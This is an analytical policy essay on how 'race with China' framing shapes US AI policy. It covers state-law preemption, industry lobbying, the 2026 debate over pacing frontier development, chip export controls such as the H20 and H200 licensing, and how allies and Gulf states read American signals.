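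On 8 May 2025 the Senate commerce committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, its Republican chairman, said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also said "we want to win against China". Abiri recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

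Two weeks later the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The leader of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and supporters ran advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

That vote is good evidence that race framing does not determine what Congress does. Senators in both parties wanted to beat China, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had warned that a country that fell behind in AI would "fall behind everywhere". Yet almost all of them rejected a measure that its supporters had presented as necessary for winning. They also had to consider other issues, including states' powers and protecting children online. The race argument may still have helped the ban pass the House.

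It is also unclear whether warnings about China helped defeat a Californian AI bill in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of powerful models to test their safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website carrying the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses.

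In December 2025, President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, which he justified partly by America's need for dominance. A president can tell federal agencies to oppose a state law, but only Congress or the courts can override it. Ferguson (June 2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, summed up Washington's position as resisting the states' initiatives while leaving responsibility to Congress.

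### The best case for federal override

The argument for federal override is stronger than its slogans suggest. Developers sell the same model across the country, and making a different version for each state would be expensive, so the strictest large state can set rules for everyone. If AI matters as much to national security as both parties say, it is odd to let legislators in Sacramento make these decisions when they aren't responsible for managing the consequences for the contest with China. Google asked the White House in 2025 for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that a "patchwork" of laws would slow innovation. Small companies would find fifty sets of rules especially hard to follow.

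Rules on American developers also do not restrain Chinese ones. If regulation delayed the best American models, some customers would switch to Chinese open-weight models, which they can run without the developer's supervision. American safety rules could then shift use toward models they do not cover. The consultancy American Global Strategies, in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, argues that the competition will depend mainly on which country can innovate and spread its technology fastest, and that heavy-handed intervention in such a fast-changing market is likely to backfire.

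These are good reasons for a single set of rules but weaker ones for having no rules at all. A national safety standard would also end the patchwork of state laws. The 2025 ban would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without creating a federal standard, so a senator could accept every argument about fragmentation and still reasonably vote against it. Congress could also apply its rules to any model a company offered in the United States, including Chinese models, though it would struggle to control models that people downloaded.

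### Who promotes the race, and what they want

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the race with China to promote its policies. One co-author described the work in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on advertisements, testimony, lobbying documents and interviews to connect what companies said about China with what they wanted from Washington.

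| Who | How they used the race | What they wanted or received |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War" | Military contracts, including a $249 million deal in 2022 |
| Palantir | Its chief executive said either America or its adversaries would "own AI" | Military contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| OpenAI | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the 2025 Action Plan | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
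| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | Ran advertisements about protecting America's "competitive edge" | No patchwork of state AI laws |
| Anthropic | Warned that China could surpass America if it built powerful AI first | Tighter chip export controls |
| Nvidia | Argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip export controls |

Anthropic and Nvidia used the same race to argue for opposite policies, which undercuts any simple claim that race framing leads to a particular law. The framing seems instead to help a proposal get a hearing, whatever the proposal is. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The defeat of the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws shows that she was exaggerating.

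Some of the industry's claims appear to have been false. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's broader conclusion that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His conclusion is limited to a race to build a decisive technology and does not cover all AI competition between the two countries.

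The method is good for identifying who benefits from the story, but it can't show that the story caused the benefits. Scale AI won its $249 million contract more than two years before it published the advertisement, although its leaders had warned about China earlier. The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI, and in 2019 the defence secretary was already asking technology companies for help. A history built from prominent successes also tends to leave out the companies that invoked China and got nothing. Some executives probably believe what they say, even when it helps their business.

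The article discloses that Transformer's editor is one of the paper's four authors. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded two of the research organisations that the article identifies as influences on Biden's China policy. The article is therefore not an independent check on the paper, though these ties do not make the evidence wrong.

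Money may also influence lawmakers without changing what they think about China. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda". A legislator who changed position to avoid the fund's opposition could still publicly cite competition with China as the reason.

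### The dispute over slowing down in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people at the leading AI companies wanted the option of slowing down. On 28 July, employees at several of these companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures on 2 August, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

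Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They wrote that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow the whole frontier together. Their opponents saw the same pressure as a reason not to slow down. American laboratories and policymakers feared that a one-sided slowdown would let China take the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The two positions are logically compatible, because the statement proposed an international effort and its opponents objected to America slowing down by itself.

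In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. In 2023 he had warned Congress that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". He kept that concern in the September essay, writing that declining to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic had also argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

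In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. He also proposed making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic was already using a 14-day version of this "speed limit", according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

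A wait of 60 to 90 days is close to the 93 days that separated the best Chinese open-weight model from the American frontier in early December. The comparison is rough because the wait would delay building a successor, not releasing the finished model. But if China did not adopt a similar rule, repeated waits could use up much of the American lead. That helps explain why Amodei could support both a speed limit at home and chip controls against China, since the controls would protect the lead that the speed limit would reduce.

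Amodei's plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that Anthropic was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. The charge is plausible for some of the proposals. A rich company can pay for risk assessments and outside testing more easily than a small competitor can, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), who is much friendlier to regulation, raised a similar concern in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed that competition was dangerous but did not want the company that was winning to decide how to control it.

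The charge of self-interest fits the speed limit less well, because a compulsory wait would most hurt the company furthest ahead in using AI to build better AI and would give its rivals time to catch up. The limit might still suit Anthropic if the company expected to lose its lead soon or wanted to avoid stricter rules later. Such motives are hard to establish, and a proposal can be good even if it is self-interested.

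Sacks had earlier cited China in arguing against regulation, saying in January 2025 that Biden's AI order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The same question applies to Amodei's proposals. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, took Anthropic's September warning seriously but had the opposite worry, that it could become an excuse for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

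People who propose working with China on safety can also face accusations of disloyalty. At a panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Such attacks may discourage other politicians from proposing joint limits, even if voters would accept them. Amodei's version of restraint still treats China as a rival, which may make it easier for American politicians to support.

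Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Parekh expects the debate to move towards "a federal floor, not a ceiling", meaning national minimum rules that states could exceed. Trump could veto such a law, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

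## Chip export controls: whether actions match the words

Chip export controls are the most expensive signal that Washington sends Beijing about AI. *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (Chan, 2026) reports that Nvidia once held about 95 per cent of its market in China and that its sales there have plummeted because of the controls. Nvidia's shareholders bear most of that loss, so the loss is a weaker sign of the government's resolve than federal spending would be. But keeping the controls still shows some resolve, because the president has to resist lobbying by one of the world's most valuable companies year after year, and Beijing can see when he gives in.

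A Chinese official could explain the controls in three ways. Washington might want containment, meaning to keep Chinese AI as weak as possible almost regardless of the consequences. In that case it would keep tightening the controls and refuse to trade them away. If it were instead using chips to bargain for something else, such as minerals, it would tighten the controls when talks went badly and loosen them when talks went well. Or it might care mainly about commerce and want to sell as many chips as it safely can, and would then loosen the controls whenever US companies had newer chips to sell at home.

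| Date | Step | China's access to American chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Wider limits on chips, and licences for Chinese companies' units abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on advanced memory and more chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
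| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, in return for a share of revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Sales of the stronger H200 allowed case by case | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies' units abroad | Unchanged in law |
| November 2026 | Licences required for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

### The Biden controls

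On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the machines used to make them. Officials said China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. The controls also affected other uses, since Chinese hospitals lost access to the best chips along with the army. American officials could answer that they had no way to check where a chip ended up. But Jake Sullivan had called for "as large of a lead as possible" three weeks earlier, and a Chinese reader who had heard that speech would have seen the controls as consistent with it.

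A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the agency presented this as closing loopholes and restricting Beijing's ability to buy and make chips critical for military advantage. The same article reported that more updates were likely at least once a year. BIS now judged chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. The main limit was a TPP of 4,800.

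In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that part of another rule was meant to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips. That means weakening an industry, which goes beyond keeping particular products from a military.

Containment best explains what Washington did in these two years. It tightened the controls three times and did not offer to loosen them in exchange for anything. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told Chinese officials in Beijing in August 2023 that national security was not negotiable. But the containment was limited to advanced computing, since American companies kept selling China ordinary chips and most other goods.

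### The H20 and the price of a licence

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025, during an escalating tariff war, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there. Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it $5.5 billion. In July the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

Two members of Trump's cabinet then explained the reversal as part of a trade. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the H20 controls as a negotiating chip in talks with China, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, connected the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets. A Chinese official who had seen the April decision as containment now had good reason to see it as bargaining. The Action Plan that the White House published the same month called for denying advanced compute to adversaries.

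In August the administration added a condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 obsolete. If he was right, the April ban had protected very little, and if he was wrong, the payment did nothing to make the chip less useful to the Chinese army. Either way, Beijing learned that Washington would relax at least some of its security controls in exchange for money.

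The clearest case of bargaining came that autumn. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to companies owned by firms on its restricted lists, and China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, both governments suspended their measures for a year. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2025) put the US suspension into effect. Chinese officials could conclude that retaliation works, which would make China harder to deter.

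### The H200 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. He said that he had told Xi, who responded positively, and that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, measured by TPP.

BIS turned the announcement into law on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would no longer presume that they should refuse a licence for such a chip, and would review each application on its merits. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 limit, if their memory bandwidth is also below a set level and they were already on sale in America. The Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

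- **American customers come first.** The sale must not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the United States.
- **China gets at most half as much.** Total exports of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50 per cent of what the company has shipped to American customers since the product's launch.
- **An independent laboratory tests the chips.** The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no stake in the sale. It checks a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has stated.
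- **The buyer screens its users.** The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and show how the buyer will keep out military users.

Under the 50 per cent cap, the number of H200s Nvidia can send to China depends on how many it has sold to American customers. If Americans had bought 2 million, Nvidia could send up to 1 million. Once American customers switch to newer chips and stop buying the H200, the Chinese allowance stops growing.

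The testing condition also helps the government collect its share. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, so the government could take its share when the chips arrived.

BIS said all this was necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It explained how the conditions would stop China's computing power from exceeding America's, but not why selling the chips would help America lead. BIS also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, so Alibaba had a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia. The location would matter little to a government worried only about how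 much compute Alibaba had, but it might matter to one concerned with who sells chips inside China or with making a gesture to Xi.

### Does selling the H200 contradict the race?

On one reading, the H200 decision shows that Washington does not believe it is in an all-out race. If the first country to build AGI will gain a permanent advantage, the US should not sell compute to China, and a quarter of the revenue is trivial compensation for doing so. Rendall and colleagues made a similar point about the loosening of the controls. The stakes may be high, since Rhodium forecasts a much larger American lead in compute under strict enforcement than under a transactional policy.

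On the other reading, the decision serves a race for market share. Jensen Huang argued that wider use of American technology would help Washington keep its lead in AI (*Trump heads to China amid Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Chinese developers who work on Nvidia's chips write software for them, which makes it expensive to switch to Huawei. Lutnick had put this more bluntly in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's sales in China also take revenue that Huawei could use to improve its own chips.

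The market-share reading fits the Action Plan's claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. It fits the rule's terms less well, because a company trying to win a market does not normally cap its sales there or serve those customers last. It is also hard to reconcile with the plan's call to deny adversaries advanced compute. Officials can't easily argue that the H200 isn't advanced compute, since BIS called it an "advanced computing commodity" in the rule's title.

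Washington may have gone back to the policy Sullivan abandoned in 2022, of staying only a couple of generations ahead. In November 2026 Bessent called the H200 the most advanced chip China could buy, and a "second tier" one, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories needed to maintain their lead. A government that wants to stay one chip generation ahead can sell last year's chip and still sincerely say it intends to win.

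The difference between a fixed lead and Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead matters a great deal to Beijing, because only a fixed lead leaves room for Chinese progress. The H200 decision is therefore real evidence against the most hostile interpretation of American aims. It is weak evidence of goodwill, because it required little sacrifice. A government that cared only about money would have made the same decision, and so would one that hoped to keep China dependent on American suppliers and cut it off later.

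### What the licence records show

In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence records that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

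BIS thus approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for, which fits neither containment nor unrestrained commerce. The approved quantity is still large. If all the approved chips were H200s, and each counted as only a quarter of one of Nvidia's newer B300s, they would equal about 220,000 B300s, compared with 160,000 in the highest estimate the Hudson Institute cited for Huawei's entire 2026 output.

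All four companies were on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, but the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Bloomberg Law reporting cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The two departments' decisions therefore contradict each other less than they seem to.

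Approval also does not mean the chips were delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia said earlier in 2026 that it had shipped only a small number of H200s to China, and Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" as Chinese companies tried to build their own alternatives. The records are therefore good evidence of what Washington was willing to sell, but not of how much compute China gained. They also count against the market-share strategy so far, because American companies need orders to gain market share.

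### Tightening again in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was elsewhere. The requirement dated from November 2023, but the guidance looked like a sudden change in attitude because the bureau issued it on 31 May 2026, about two weeks after Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing.

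Exporters had become unsure of the requirement because Biden's officials had moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, and Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce that rule. Congress's audit office added to the confusion on 12 May 2026 by finding that the announcement itself counted as a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress before it could formally take effect (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). A Chinese analyst who saw the guidance as a strategic response to the summit would have misread a largely administrative step.

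The remote-access rule of November 2026 was a real change. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

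This and the H200 rule together form a fairly coherent policy. Chinese companies may buy a limited number of older chips at home, under licence, but can no longer count on renting newer ones abroad. That fits the aim of staying a generation ahead better than the aim of winning market share, because Nvidia's foreign customers lose some of their Chinese business under the new rule.

The administration issued the rule in a much less coherent way. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency rarely announces that others wrote its rule. Earlier that month, Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions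 On China* (2026). Huang had also just resigned from Nvidia over an affair with a former executive of a company that bought its chips. American officials suspect the former executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Members of both parties were using the scandal to demand tighter controls.

Trump himself sounded reluctant. "If you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China," he said, adding that he understood both sides, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. Political Wire's *Trump Divide On China Policy Breaks Into Public View* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the administration was "openly divided" over how hard to press China on AI and that Trump had not wanted to "insult China".

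China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). That wording would let Beijing blame people around Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks officials in Beijing see divisions in the administration as a cause of the new controls, and so want to protect their relationship with the president (China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026)). If she is right, they took the rule more as evidence of who was winning a policy dispute in Washington than of what Trump wanted.

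The rule may also have required less resolve than it seemed to. Senior American officials told reporters before the summit that they did not expect China to retaliate if Washington closed loopholes, and a step is a weak signal of resolve when the government taking it expects no retaliation.

The controls also remain open to bargaining. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in December and that their trade truce expires on 10 January. Washington could therefore grant those licences generously or refuse them, depending on how the talks go. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see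 how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

### Whether inconsistency matters

Trump's race language can't explain these changes. He promised American dominance in January 2025 and was still promising to win in September 2026, while his administration banned the H20, allowed it, allowed the much stronger H200 and then restricted rented compute. The changes match the timing of trade talks, lobbying, a spying scandal and a lost election more closely. The language may still limit which policies are possible. No official proposed selling China the best American chips without restrictions, and officials said every decision, whether it tightened or loosened controls, would help America lead.

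Inconsistency does little harm to the controls' most direct function, because a chip that never reaches China cannot train a Chinese model, whatever Beijing believes about American resolve. That belief matters when Washington threatens further controls to change China's behavior. Washington has repeatedly carried out such threats, so Beijing can't dismiss them as bluffs, but Washington has also bargained controls away within months. Beijing therefore has reason to expect that Washington will carry out a threat and then reverse it in response to the right countermeasure, which encourages retaliation more than compliance.

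The loosening does little to reassure Beijing, because this president or the next can undo it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using American chips saves a Chinese company $100 million a year, but a sudden cut-off would cost it $400 million. Relying on them pays only if the chance of a cut-off in any year is below 25 per cent. After watching Washington block and unblock the H20 within three months, a cautious manager might well put it higher. Unpredictable controls can therefore push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency even while they can still buy American chips. China's chip industry was already hurrying to escape American restrictions when Trump moved to loosen them, Ruwitch (2025) reported in *In the shadow of U.S. export controls, China rallies its own chip*.

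Unpredictable export controls are probably useful in the short run, as a hawk could argue, because Chinese companies that cannot plan around American chips waste money preparing for several outcomes. But the unpredictability undermines the market-share strategy, which depends on Chinese developers trusting that American chips will still be available in five years.

Congress may soon make part of the policy harder to reverse. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate banking committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them, championed by Jim Banks, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Trump could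 still allow sales of the H200, but he could no longer offer Xi the more advanced chips in a trade deal. The ban would give Beijing firmer evidence of American intentions than any speech or BIS rule has.

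## How allies and other countries read the message

American officials want other governments to conclude from the AI race that American technology is the safe choice, that aligning with Washington will get them more of it, and that they will suffer later if they buy Chinese systems. Those governments can check these claims against what Washington lets them buy, which changed several times between 2025 and late 2026.

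### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and that the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice. He warned that governments that accepted cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, such as security cameras and 5G equipment, were chaining themselves to an "authoritarian master". He also said that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he complained about his European hosts' laws, warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

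About 60 countries, including France, Germany, India and China, signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Signing was easy, so it is weak evidence of any country's loyalties, but Vance's warning clearly did not stop American allies from signing alongside China. At the same summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI and rejected the idea that Europe had already lost the race. She accepted the race framing but, contrary to Vance's intent, presented Europe as a third competitor.

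The Commission also dropped a draft law on liability for harm caused by AI that week. Its officials denied giving in to American pressure. The draft had been stuck for a long time, so the speech may have had nothing to do with the decision.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Vance offered partnership to everyone in the room, but the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January, was about to divide their countries into groups. The rule required authorisation to send advanced chips to many more countries than before, with an exception for 18 allies and partners, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

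| Group | Examples | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies and partners | Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | No licence needed for most purchases |
| Most other countries | Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Licences likely until the country reached its limit, roughly 50,000 chips through 2027, then refusal |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Officials would normally refuse |

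Small orders did not count towards a country's limit, and trusted companies could apply for permission to build larger data centres. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful models that developers kept private.

Biden's officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting American compute through third countries. But most of the world could also see from the rule how far Washington trusted it. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 countries in the top group, and two European commissioners publicly objected on behalf of the rest. Poland, Switzerland and Israel were unhappy too. Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule because it would cost them sales. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued that countries in the middle group would decide they could not rely on American supplies and turn to China. He made the case for looser controls by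 citing the race with China, which the rule's defenders also cited to justify tighter ones.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day to begin a tour of the Gulf, where he wanted to sell chips to governments in the middle group.

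The Trump administration then came close to restoring tiers in another form. In March 2026 the press reported a draft rule that would have sorted chip buyers by order size. According to *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, orders below 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest checks, and larger ones would have needed advance approval. Orders above 200,000 would have required security assurances from the buyer's government and investment in American AI by the buyer. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought such a broad rule would make allies suspect that Washington wanted bargaining leverage more than security.

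The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect Trump's views. But foreign buyers had learned that some officials wanted to make investment in America a condition of supply.

### The American AI Exports Program

Three days later the Commerce Department invited companies to submit proposals for the American AI Exports Program, which Trump had ordered in July 2025. Through the program, Washington helps companies sell AI abroad, whereas the Diffusion Rule limited what other countries could buy.

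A group of American companies assembles a package of chips, data, models, cybersecurity and industry-specific applications. If the commerce secretary approves the package, American diplomats can offer it to foreign governments from what the Commerce Department calls a "menu". A health ministry could buy a working system from one group instead of choosing a cloud provider, a model and a security company separately. The sellers get diplomatic support, faster export licence reviews and help applying for federal finance, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

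The programme started slowly. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the rollout. The International Trade Administration (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the programme, reported in July that it had received 78 applications. The department approved the first 33 groups on 16 November, almost 16 months after Trump's order. A second phase opened on 30 November, allowing companies to apply with a package for a single deal without covering every layer.

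By then the programme had a list of approved sellers, but this didn't show that it had won customers, and that may be hard to show later too. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the government could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If another government buys Salesforce software next year, it will be hard to tell whether the programme led to the sale.

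On the day it approved the sellers, the Commerce Department also issued the rule that added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Lutnick had judged these countries to present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diverting chips. The department was therefore advertising American AI to the world while making it harder for five promising markets to buy the chips. It can answer that sellers need to know their customers and that requiring a licence is not the same as refusing a sale. But it issued the rule without first asking for comments, so those governments had no chance to object beforehand.

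### The Gulf agreements

Gulf governments are the clearest example of Washington's promise that countries aligned with the United States will get access to its technology. According to Fudan University, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted American security conditions in 2025, including removing Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. That November, the Commerce Department authorised exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

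Qatar's agreement, from November 2026, is much larger. It allows up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company can receive up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The agreement has rules on who may enter the buildings, who may use the chips remotely and how operators must check their customers. American companies would therefore manage two-thirds of the compute, which protects Washington's interests better than a promise from the Qatari government alone.

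The Gulf governments had little choice of supplier, however. If the chips for Qatar are comparable to Nvidia's B300, the agreement covers almost twice as many as the highest estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026. Even a Gulf ruler indifferent to the contest between Washington and Beijing would have had to buy American chips. The bargain also did not always depend on concessions. According to a summary in Just Security's *export controls* archive, the US significantly relaxed controls on the UAE in 2026, and it is unclear what America got in return.

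### Allies that make chips and machines

Washington asks more of countries that make chips or chipmaking machines, because it wants them to give up sales to China. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines after long negotiations with American officials, though neither government named China as the target. Japan's rules covered 23 types of equipment.

The two governments did what Washington wanted and lost sales as a result, but they presented their rules as ordinary security measures and did not mention the race. They may have shared American worries in private, or they may have feared that Washington would otherwise use its own laws to stop the sales. Either way, the coalition did not depend on its members repeating American language.

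South Korea is especially exposed to US export controls because Samsung and SK Hynix own large chip factories in China that need American equipment. In 2025 Washington withdrew the standing permission that let the companies supply those factories and replaced it with approvals they must renew each year. An allied government could reasonably conclude that siding with the United States gets its concerns heard but gives it little certainty about future rules.

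In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to models. By July 2026 it had 24 members, counting the United States and the European Union (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*). Members include Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, India, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. In August the department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods between allies (PYMNTS, 2026, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*).

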